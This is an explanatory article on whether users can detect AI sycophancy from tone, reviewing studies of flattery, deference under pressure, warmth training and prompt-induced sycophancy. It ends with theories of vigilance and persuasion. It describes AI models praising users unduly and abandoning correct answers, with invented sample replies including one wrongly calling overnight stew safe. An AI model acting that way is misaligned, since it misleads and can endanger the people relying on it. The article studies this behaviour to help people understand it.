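# Can Non-Expert Users Detect AI Sycophancy from Tone Alone?

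## What does it mean to detect sycophancy from tone?

In AI research, sycophancy is the tendency of a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to agree with, praise or validate its user more than the evidence or the merits warrant. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that it admitted was too flattering. Companies tune their models on human ratings of answers, and people tend to rate an answer higher when it affirms them. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts, and 88.7% of them agreed that this kind of training is the main cause of sycophancy.

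Many people ask chatbots about things they cannot check themselves, but they can always see how the reply is phrased. Whether the phrasing is enough for them to detect sycophancy depends first on how sycophancy is defined.

A human sycophant wants something, such as a promotion, a favour or a sale. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a model has no such aim, and that its sycophancy results from training data and design choices. A user who looks for a hidden motive may therefore be looking for something that does not exist. Detecting sycophancy means distinguishing replies that are too favourable to the user from those that are not.

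### Four behaviours under one name

The term "sycophancy" covers at least four behaviours, which roughly match the four mechanisms that Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*.

The most familiar form of sycophancy is praise that the user has not earned. A second is agreement with a view the user has stated, as when someone writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees. A third, acceptance of the user's framing, is harder to see because the user may not have stated a view. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longboarder who, after some bad falls and a near miss with a car, asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o gave strategies for doing so, while a human adviser replied that fear was a good ally. The last form is giving up a correct answer when the user objects without offering any new reason.

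Praise and agreement often occur together, but Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that models represent them separately.

Researchers do not agree on which behaviours count as sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all the experts (94.3%) thought sycophancy was a significant problem. Their average ratings were very stable, with a reliability of .960 (1 is perfect), but the reliability of any single expert was only .184, so two experts chosen at random may well disagree about the same reply.

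When a model sided with the user's position, experts rated it about equally sycophantic whether it did so openly (an average of 1.13) or through selective framing and omission (1.20). For behaviour aimed at the user as a person, ratings differed greatly depending on how open it was. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveyed deference averaged 0.21, barely above neutral. Even specialists therefore agree less that there is anything to detect when a model's deference to the person is subtle.

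### One question, four answers

Tone here means how a text reply is phrased, including its praise, warmth, enthusiasm and formality, not how a voice sounds. Du and colleagues note that AI sycophancy mostly reaches people as text, with exclamation marks and emoticons replacing smiles and nods. Stance is the position the reply takes, whatever its tone. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, also distinguish the content of a model's reply from its phrasing.

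Take an invented case. A cook tells a chatbot that a pot of chicken stew sat on the stove overnight, about ten hours, and asks for confirmation that ten minutes of boiling will make it safe. It won't. Boiling kills most bacteria, but some kinds leave toxins that survive the heat. The cook might get any of these replies:

| | Honest stance | Sycophantic stance |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm tone** | "Good on you for checking first, and I know it hurts to lose a whole pot. Please throw it out, though. Some bacteria leave toxins that boiling won't destroy." | "Great thinking! You clearly know your way around a kitchen. Ten minutes at a rolling boil will sort it out, so enjoy your stew!" |
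| **Plain tone** | "No. Some bacteria leave toxins that survive boiling. Discard the stew." | "Yes. Ten minutes of boiling kills the bacteria that grow at room temperature. The stew is safe to eat." |

The reply at the bottom right reads like a food-safety leaflet and contains no flattery, but following it could put the cook in hospital. A reader wary of gushing would be most likely to mark down the reply at the top left, which compliments and sympathises.

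Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built such replies in *FIGS* by having a model write two replies to each of 50 requests for advice. Both replies in a pair opened with the same warm sentence and went through the same reasoning, and every reply was 90 to 140 words long. One then reached the conclusion that the facts supported, and the other simply endorsed the user. The researchers ran the pairs through an automated scorer that looks for language validating the user's feelings. The scorer comes from ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' test of social sycophancy, and it flagged all of the honest replies and 96% of the sycophantic ones.

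Cheng and colleagues meant such scores for comparing overall rates. In their first study, models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, against 22% for human advisers. That comparison does not require any single warm reply to be sycophantic. But a study of human detection that treated the scorer's verdicts as the correct answers would be circular, because people can trivially detect sycophancy from warmth if warmth counts as sycophancy by definition. The question is substantive only if the definition leaves tone out, as in the rule that Li and colleagues propose, where politeness and a friendly manner are not sycophantic by themselves. Under that rule, a reply is sycophantic when the user has given some cue, the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction.

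Praise is a difficult case because it is a feature of tone and, when the user hasn't earned it, also a form of sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues accept that a reply may reach the right verdict and still flatter the person who asked. But the wording shows only that the model has praised something. To tell whether "this is a superb essay" is sycophantic, a reader has to know whether the essay is superb.

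### Why one reply rarely settles the matter

Suppose the model behind the bottom-right reply has a wrong idea about boiling and would tell anyone that the stew was fine. The reply would then be a dangerous error but not sycophancy, even though the cook would read the same words.

The two cases differ in how the model would have replied to a user who held the opposite view, or none, and the cook never sees that reply. Sycophancy is in this sense counterfactual. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) define it by how far a model moves towards a user's unsupported claim relative to the answer it would otherwise give. They put each multiple-choice question to a model twice, once alone and once with somebody's preferred answer attached, and counted how often the answer changed. Claude Sonnet 5 took up the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude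 Opus 5 only 21%. A person who got one agreeable answer from each model could not see that difference.

Shapira and colleagues also judge a shift by the support available at the time, so a model can defer too much even when the unsupported claim it accepts happens to be true. Vennemeyer and colleagues take the narrower view that agreement with a correct claim is genuine agreement. They too had to look beyond the reply, using only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, because otherwise they could not have told deference from ignorance.

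Shapira and colleagues also told models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in another that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief distorted the answers about equally in both conditions. At least for factual questions, the model does not seem to be changing its answer to please the person reading it, so a suspicious reader would have no pretense to detect.

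Moral disputes offer a cleaner test because an experimenter can present each side as the user's own. A model that backs both sides contradicts itself, so *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this pattern as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation. Either reply alone might look like a fair judgment.

Longer conversations give readers somewhat more evidence of sycophancy because they can show a model reversing itself. Pulipaka and colleagues ran eight models through conversations in which a simulated user kept pressing, and 94% of the failures they identified came after the first reply. But reversals are often justified. In 55 of their scenarios, the user brought valid new evidence partway through. A measure that counts every change of position flagged 25 of the resulting conversations, but the researchers' own judge, which assessed whether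 the change was warranted, cleared 14 of those 25. To tell whether a reversal is sycophantic, readers have to consider what the user said before it, which is a matter of content rather than tone.

Some sycophantic replies, however, are easy to recognize. Vennemeyer and colleagues illustrate their categories with a model that calls the user brilliant and then agrees that 18 − 12 is 5. Anyone can tell that this reply is sycophantic, because they can do the subtraction themselves and safely assume that the model can too.

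### Who is judging

Most people cannot check the answer about the stew themselves. "Non-expert" can mean someone who lacks the subject knowledge to check an answer, or someone who doesn't know how models behave and may never have heard that the hope expressed in a question can influence a chatbot's answer. A food microbiologist who has never used a chatbot would immediately reject both sycophantic replies, whatever their tone. An engineer who tests language models might know nothing about bacterial toxins, but would know to open a fresh chat and ask about the stew without hinting at the answer they want. A finding about one kind of non-expert may not hold for the other. Tone matters most to people who lack both kinds of knowledge.

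It also matters whether the person judging is the target, whom the model flatters or agrees with, or an observer, who reads or watches the exchange. Flattery between people often has an audience, as in a meeting or a classroom, and Du and colleagues observe that bystanders may ridicule it. A chatbot usually flatters one person in private, so the target is the only witness. An experiment that gives participants someone else's transcript is therefore testing observers.

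For some years researchers hardly tested either. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none measured how people perceive it.

### Catching more by suspecting more

When people judge replies for sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies they catch is a misleading measure of detection. Someone who calls every reply sycophantic catches all the sycophantic ones without distinguishing them from other replies.

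Psychologists handle this by splitting performance in two. Sensitivity is how well a judge separates sycophantic replies from honest ones. Response bias is the judge's general readiness to call a reply sycophantic, whether or not it is. The split needs two figures: the hit rate, which is the share of sycophantic replies that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of honest replies that the judge flags by mistake. The usual measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

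d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives a z of 0, and 84% gives about 1. The picture behind the formula is that every reply leaves the judge with some impression of flattery, stronger on average for sycophantic replies than for honest ones, and that the judge flags whatever passes a personal cut-off. The distance between the two averages is d′. The position of the cut-off is the bias.

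Here are two invented users, each of whom reads 100 sycophantic and 100 honest replies.

| | Sycophantic replies flagged | Honest replies flagged | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 80 | 60 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| User B | 50 | 28 | 0.00 | −0.58 | 0.58 |

Users A and B are about equally good at telling sycophantic replies from honest ones. Their values of d′ are practically the same, and A judges 120 of the 200 replies correctly while B judges 122 correctly. A catches more sycophantic replies than B (80 against 50) only because A is more inclined to call any reply sycophantic, which also leads A to accuse more honest replies (60 against 28). Neither user is very good at the task. Shown one sycophantic and one honest reply side by side, a judge with a d′ of about 0.6 would pick out the sycophantic one roughly two times in three. A and B differ in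 how they treat the honest answers, and so in their trust calibration, the match between how much a user trusts a system's answers and how reliable those answers are.

An experiment therefore has to include honest replies, or it cannot distinguish A from B. The choice of honest replies also matters. If they are all plain and the sycophantic ones all gush, a reader who flags gushing will score perfectly, and the result will reflect how the experimenter chose the replies.

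A reader who applies the same habit to the four replies about the stew, flagging the warm ones, catches one of the two sycophantic replies and wrongly flags one of the two honest ones. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 50%, so d′ is zero. The habit can do better than that only if a warm tone and a sycophantic stance tend to go together in chatbots' actual replies.

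## Is an AI's tone a reliable sign of sycophancy?

Psychologists use the term cue validity for how strongly a visible sign is associated with what it is supposed to indicate. The cue validity of an effusive tone depends on how much more often sycophantic replies are effusive than honest ones.

Take 1,000 invented replies, of which 30% are sycophantic. Suppose that 70% of the sycophantic replies are effusive, and 40% of the honest ones.

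| | Effusive | Plain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Honest | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| **Share that is sycophantic** | **43%** | **18%** | **30%** |

Tone is informative here. A user who knew these rates should raise their estimated chance of sycophancy from 30% to 43% after an effusive reply and lower it to 18% after a plain one. But most effusive replies are still honest, and nearly one in five plain replies is sycophantic. Someone who flagged every effusive reply as sycophantic, and no plain ones, would have a d′ of about 0.78.

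To measure how often sycophancy accompanies a given tone, researchers would need a large sample of ordinary conversations, and they would have to work out what the model would have told a user with a different view in each one. People's impressions cannot replace that work. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated the replies they found more sycophantic as more empathetic too, but they may have inferred one quality from the other. Most of the useful evidence comes from experiments that change a model's tone and then check its answers.

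### Training a model to be warm

The best evidence of a link comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the rewritten conversations: two of Meta's Llama models, Mistral-Small, Alibaba's Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself.

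Each warm model answered the same questions as its original. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points. In their online summary, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

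To separate deference from ordinary error, the researchers added a false belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion.

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Instructing the same three models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training them to be warm.

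In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth is to blame. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with ChatGPT's original replies and once with the replies made warm. The original replies often lowered test scores as much as the warm ones. Llama's score on the misconceptions test fell from 74% to 65% with either version, and a DeepSeek model's trivia score fell from 49% to 35% with the original replies and to 44% with the warm ones. The researchers attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

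Their objection is stronger for accuracy than for sycophancy. On their sycophancy test, the three models already agreed with the user about 94% to 96% of the time before any fine-tuning, so warmth could hardly raise the rate. Model size may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style comparison on models with at least 32 billion. Of the five models Ibrahim and colleagues studied, only the smallest scored lower on a test of general knowledge after fine-tuning. Perhaps almost any fine-tuning harms a small model, while training for warmth in particular harms a larger one.

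The link also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had thirteen models play characters who differed in agreeableness. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, and in Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was very strong (0.868, where 1 is perfect). In GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation was negative (−0.475).

If Ibrahim and colleagues are right about warmth, someone choosing between a warm chatbot and a terse one could reasonably count the warmth against it. But their experiment compares two versions of a model, and the warm version is warm even when it answers correctly. Tone can therefore help people already using the warm chatbot decide which replies to doubt only if it is warmer when it defers to them than when it doesn't.

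### Praise and agreement inside a model

If a single mechanism inside the model produced both flattery and deference, the two would tend to increase together, and readers could treat visible praise as a sign of hidden deference. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether such a mechanism exists.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it uses a long list of numbers to represent the text so far. The researchers recorded these numbers for replies that agreed with a user's false claim and for replies that did not. The difference between the two groups' averages is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to sycophantic agreement. They found directions for genuine agreement (with a true claim) and for praise in the same way.

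In Qwen3-30B, the internal directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity dropped to about 0.07. The model therefore represents agreement with a true claim differently from agreement with a false one, even though the two replies can read exactly alike. The praise direction's similarity to both kinds of agreement stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

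Distinct directions could still affect behaviour jointly, so the researchers also added or subtracted one direction at a time while the model was writing and counted how often each of the three behaviours occurred. The table gives the average change in the targeted behaviour, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
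|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

These are averages over all layers, and the intervention worked better in some layers than in others. In 11% to 63% of layers, depending on the model and the behaviour, it changed the behaviour by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as the side effect. On a harder set of questions, where users often had real misconceptions, the researchers could still change sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as anything else.

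A model's praise and deference can therefore each increase without the other, but they may still be related in the replies people actually get. Vennemeyer and colleagues built their examples so that praise and correctness varied independently, and they had no natural conversations on which to test praise. Even with separate mechanisms, praise and deference will occur together if training rewards both, and human raters may well reward both.

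Praise is a better guide to flattery itself. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to whether the praise exceeded what the user's contribution and likely ability deserved. It also scored the replies by the amount of praise alone. Given one reply with excessive praise and one without, this score ranked the excessive one higher about 85% of the time. Adding information about the user and the quality of the contribution raised the figure to 92%. When two experienced schoolteachers who knew nothing about the scoring system supplied the labels, the figures were 76% and 84%.

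Some of that success is automatic, because a reply without praise cannot contain too much of it. A compliment is less helpful to a user who wants to know whether their work is good. The researchers estimated how much praise each contribution deserved. For GPT-5.4, the average estimate rose from 0.04 for the least deserving tenth of contributions to 8.12 for the most deserving tenth, but the praise the model gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87 on the same scale.

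The subject of the conversation also matters. The researchers judged GPT-5.4's praise excessive in 49.6% of replies to moral reasoning questions, but in no more than 2.8% of replies in school mathematics, chemistry or economics. An automated count still found some praise in over half of the model's replies in those three subjects, though it was often just "that's correct". A compliment is therefore much better grounds for suspicion in a discussion of ethics than in these subjects.

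### Equal warmth, unequal accuracy

An experiment by Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, comes closest to holding tone constant while varying sycophancy. They made four versions of the model GPT-5.4-mini by changing its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything.

The objective version was told to put accuracy first, keep its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it, and skip unnecessary praise. The baseline version had no special instructions. The soft-sycophantic version was told to begin by agreeing, voice any concern gently, and move towards the user's view if the user objected. The hard-sycophantic version was told never to say that the user was wrong. The two sycophantic versions had almost identical tone instructions, which asked for warm, validating and supportive language, and differed mainly in how they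 were to handle a user's mistakes.

Naveed and Fain ran published tests on all four. GPT-4o judged whether replies to more than 8,000 prompts validated the user and whether they accepted the user's framing. In 1,591 moral disputes, the model received each side's account separately and could tell both that they were not at fault. On each of the 3,160 questions in the final test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answer and argued for a different one.

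| Version | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both sides of a dispute | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.09% | 20.33% | 19.42% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 78.40% | 50.47% | 24.64% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94.31% | 58.83% | 40.73% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94.32% | 71.59% | 62.73% | 8.7% |

The soft and hard versions validated users equally often, at 94.31% and 94.32%. Under pressure, the soft version still ended with the right answer on 44.7% of questions, and the hard version on only 8.7%. A user who went by how often the chatbot validated them would have judged the two equally trustworthy, even though the soft version was about five times as likely to keep a correct answer. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain this gap, since all four versions scored between 53% and 54.4% on a broad test that included no user opinions.

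Across all four versions, tone was related to accuracy, since the version that validated least was also the most accurate. But Naveed and Fain built that pattern into the prompts by telling the same version to be accurate and to skip praise. Tone also fails as a cue where a user would need it most, because the largest drop in accuracy was between the two versions that validated equally.

The similar validation scores are limited evidence that the soft and hard versions matched in tone. The score records whether a reply validates the user, not how strongly, so the hard version may have been more effusive. The validation figures also come from personal questions and opinions, while the accuracy figures come from factual ones. Another test measured how positive the replies were, with similar results. When a user said they really liked a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, feedback became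 more positive in 91.6% of comparisons for the soft version and 90.4% for the hard one. The baseline reached 94.7%, so an ordinary chatbot echoed users' enthusiasm at least as often as one instructed never to contradict them.

In Naveed and Fain's first study, 200 participants each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions: stricter content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the conversation on five-point scales.

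Participants rated the objective version lowest. Its average rating for respect was 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. After adjustment for topic and participants' initial views, the objective version scored 0.71 to 0.81 points below the other three versions on respect and 0.47 to 0.64 points below them on satisfaction. On trust, it scored 0.52 points below the baseline. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the baseline on any of the three measures.

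People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline.

In the second study, 198 other people wrote two complaint emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and got feedback on their drafts from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added 14.7 words on average when revising, and those with the soft-sycophantic version added 6.7. An automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

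The researchers did not ask participants whether their chatbot was sycophantic, so these studies do not measure detection. But in the first study, people rated a model instructed never to contradict them no lower on trust than an ordinary model. They had little chance to catch it making a clear error, because the policy questions had no agreed right answer. Naveed and Fain also note that they did not vary tone and agreement separately. The objective version disagreed more readily and gave little praise, and either could have lowered its ratings.

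### When developers change the tone

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied receptive language separately from deference. In receptive language, a speaker acknowledges the other person's view and looks for common ground without necessarily giving way. To measure deference, the researchers gave models moral disputes in two forms, as the user's own story and as a neutral third-person account, and compared the verdicts. A score of 0.5 means the verdict did not depend on who was telling the story, and a higher score means it shifted in the user's favour.

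GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50, although GPT-5.6 Terra was much more receptive than the other two. A user who took its softer manner for deference would have been wrong, at least in disputes of this kind. Isley and colleagues caution that the models may defer to users in other ways.

The researchers then tried to make the two less receptive models more receptive. When they asked for receptive language, deference rose from 0.47 to 0.56 in Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 in Gemini 3.7 Flash, which fits what Ibrahim and colleagues found with warmth. When they had each model write its answer first and then rephrase it receptively, the replies became far more receptive but deference hardly changed, ending at 0.48 and 0.50 respectively. Whether a softer tone comes with more deference therefore depends partly on how the developer produced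 that tone, which users cannot see.

Developers can also make a model's tone plainer. In the example of the 1,000 invented replies, users might complain about flattery, and the developer might respond by training the model to gush less. The model would be as sycophantic as before, but only 20% of its sycophantic replies and 10% of its honest ones would be effusive.

| | Effusive | Plain | Total |
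|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Honest | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| **Share that is sycophantic** | **46%** | **28%** | **30%** |

An effusive reply is now slightly more likely to be sycophantic than before (46%, up from 43%), but effusive replies have become rare. Of the 300 sycophantic replies, 240 are now plain, up from 90, and the d′ of a user who flags effusive replies falls from 0.78 to 0.44. Plain replies are sycophantic 28% of the time, barely less than the overall rate of 30%, so a plain tone is hardly any reassurance. The chatbot would seem more honest than before, and users who had learned from the old version that plain replies were fairly safe would now trust them too much.

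## Why might people be good or bad at spotting flattery?

Any information that tone carries about sycophancy helps only readers who notice it and draw the right conclusion. Two theories that predate today's chatbots give reasons to expect that people will or won't do this. Epistemic vigilance, a theory from philosophy and cognitive science, covers communication in general, while the persuasion knowledge model, from consumer research, covers dealings with people who want to sell something.

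### Two checks on what people hear

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue on evolutionary grounds that people have mental checks, which they call epistemic vigilance, for adjusting how much they trust speakers. Listeners want true information, but speakers want to produce some effect on the listener, and a falsehood may do that better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Because people still listen, Sperber and colleagues infer that they adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

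People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians pass within inches of strangers without worrying, but they keep track of where others are heading and become more alert when someone behaves oddly.

Some of the checks concern the source. A reliable speaker has to be competent (have real information) and benevolent (intend to share it). Both can vary with the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues imagine a woman who is reliable about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Tracking every speaker by topic and situation takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that the article describes, trustworthiness judgments made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second had a correlation of 0.73 with judgments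 made without a time limit.

Listeners also check the content of what they hear. They have to recall related beliefs to understand a sentence, so they can notice a conflict with those beliefs with little extra effort. Suppose Andy believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that Gil is 22. Almost nobody qualifies as a doctor by that age, so Andy has to doubt either Lucy or his own belief about Gil. His choice depends on how much he trusts Lucy and how sure he was that Gil is a doctor.

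If people run both checks all the time, they should be hard to fool. Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the article, later defended that conclusion in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). An experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had seemed to contradict it. Participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. If they were distracted at that point, they tended to remember false statements as true, as if people believe a statement first and doubt it afterwards.

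Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care what a monishna is. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found that participants did not automatically believe them. Even small children are selective about whom they believe. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

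### Why agreement gets through

Sperber and colleagues were not writing about chatbots, but their account of the content check implies that it would usually miss sycophancy. A sycophantic reply supports something the user already believes or hopes, so there is usually no clash to detect.

The cook who left a stew out overnight believes that ten minutes of boiling will make it safe. The cook therefore accepts a "yes" from the chatbot but is more likely to examine an honest "no", and may well decide that the chatbot is being overcautious. Checking claims against existing beliefs protects people from strangers' falsehoods, but here it helps the cook hold on to a mistake, whatever the tone of the two replies.

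People should still catch some sycophancy by checking the content of a response against what they already believe. A student who knows they spent only an hour on an essay has reason to doubt a model that calls it superb. In a longer conversation, users should notice a reversal more easily than agreement from the start, because they remember the model's earlier answer. An observer who thinks the user is wrong will also notice immediately when the model agrees with the user.

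The source check is not much more help. A user who has seen a chatbot answer dozens of neutral questions correctly will probably also trust its answer to the question in which they let slip what they were hoping to hear. The chatbot is like the woman with the Japanese prints, who is reliable except when she is selling. Her customers know when she is selling, but chatbot users have to realise that their own wording has made the answer less reliable. Praise and sympathy also make a chatbot seem benevolent without showing that its information is sound.

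### Watching for lies without catching them

Some critics doubt that vigilance works well even between people. Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, accepts that listeners watch for deception but denies that they often detect it. In a typical lie-detection experiment, participants watch videos of strangers and judge who is lying. They are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a judge with no bias toward either answer, that accuracy gives a d′ of about 0.2, a third of the value for the two invented users whose d′ was about 0.6.

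People do badly partly because they rely on the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that tested this belief, five found that liars avert their gaze more than truth-tellers, six found the opposite, and 35 found no relationship. So a belief about a cue can be common worldwide even when the cue has practically no validity. Effusiveness is probably a better cue to sycophancy in some chatbots than looking away is to lying, but the number of people who believe in it wouldn't be evidence for or against its validity.

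Michaelian also argues that the experiments with children are weaker evidence than they seem. The experimenters had told the children that a puppet was mean or a liar, or had let them see it make mistakes, and refusing to believe a known liar is much easier than identifying an unknown one.

Michaelian adopts the communication researcher Timothy Levine's explanation of why adults detect lies slightly better than chance. Levine compares lie detection to a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which everybody scores about 55. Scores differ little between students, so it is more likely that ten questions are easy enough for everyone to get right, and everyone guesses on the other 90, than that each student has learned a tenth of the material. Similarly, a few liars are so transparent that almost anyone catches them, and the rest deceive almost everyone. Michaelian concludes that people mostly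 trust by default and scrutinise a speaker only when something unusual prompts them, but that they do it well when they do.

If sycophancy works the same way, whether people detect it will depend more on the reply than on the reader. Nearly everyone will notice when a model calls the user brilliant and agrees that 18 − 12 is 5, but very few will recognize the plain "Yes" about the stew as sycophantic. The comparison is loose, since lie detection usually involves faces and voices, and a sycophantic model may not be hiding anything.

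Chatbots may also prompt less scrutiny than human flatterers do. Du and colleagues observe that skilled flatterers take the initiative by steering the conversation towards subjects that invite praise, or by endorsing a position before the other person has finished stating it. A chatbot usually agrees only after the user has stated a view. People also expect a chatbot to accommodate them because they use it as a service, so deference that would seem odd in a colleague looks like an ordinary answer.

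Michaelian argues that communication is reliable mostly because speakers are honest. Lying can damage their reputations, makes most of them feel bad, and takes mental effort, because they have to suppress the truth and keep the story coherent. Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers' honesty results largely from listeners' vigilance.

Neither side's account is reassuring about chatbots. A model feels no guilt about agreeing with a user, and its training may make agreeing easier than disagreeing. The human ratings used in training are the closest thing to discipline from listeners, but they tend to reward affirmation. If Sperber is right that listeners get the honesty they enforce, lenient listeners should expect something like sycophancy. OpenAI did withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o, but people apply that kind of pressure only to flattery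 they notice, so a model that agrees too readily in a plain tone would largely escape it.

### When a compliment becomes a tactic

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe the targets of persuasion as active participants with goals of their own. A customer trying on a coat draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the coat, including its cloth, its cut and a fair price for it. Agent knowledge is about the shop assistant, such as whether they are an expert on coats or new to the job. Persuasion knowledge is about how selling works. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, define it as familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

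People gain some of this knowledge by noticing that a remark is a persuasion tactic. A customer who hears "that colour really suits you" in three shops in one afternoon may realise that shop assistants say it to everyone. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning, because the customer now hears a sales technique instead of a comment on the colour. Chatbot users can come to hear "Great question!" in the same way, and may then ignore the phrase wherever it appears.

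A change of meaning can be mistaken. The model explains how people respond to whatever they take to be persuasion, so it predicts when they will be suspicious but not whether they will be right. Recognising persuasion also doesn't always lower trust. Four studies in *Beyond Skepticism* showed that people can find a seller more credible when they draw on their persuasion knowledge.

People often fail to use the persuasion knowledge they have. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) investigated when people do use it, with a salesperson's flattery as one of the tactics. They compared targets, who were mentally busy with the encounter, with observers, who had attention to spare. They also varied how easily an ulterior motive came to mind. As Chen Xing explains in *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, they did this by having the salesperson flatter the customer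 either before the purchase, when there was still a sale to win, or after it.

When the salesperson's motive was obvious, targets and observers both used their persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When the motive was less obvious, the busy targets used this knowledge less than the observers did and rated the salesperson as more sincere.

Campbell and Kirmani explain the difference by saying that people form impressions in two steps. First, a person who says pleasant things automatically seems pleasant. The second step, correcting that impression for circumstances such as a commission, takes effort. Targets have to follow the conversation and think of replies, so they may never reach the second step unless the motive is obvious.

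Further experiments support this account. When the researchers first made people think about persuasion motives in a way unrelated to the sale, even busy targets became more suspicious. When they turned observers' thoughts to something else, observers with attention to spare could fail to suspect anything. So targets can be suspicious if the idea comes to mind easily. Vanity may also play a part, because a target, unlike an observer, has a reason to want the compliment to be true.

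Chatbot users may be less busy than customers in a shop. They can reread a reply and think about it for as long as they like. They can also question it without embarrassment, whereas Michaelian lists the awkwardness of cross-examining a speaker as one reason people seldom check for lies. But someone asking a chatbot for help is usually occupied with a problem, such as a draft due that evening, when they encounter the flattery.

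### Software with nothing to sell

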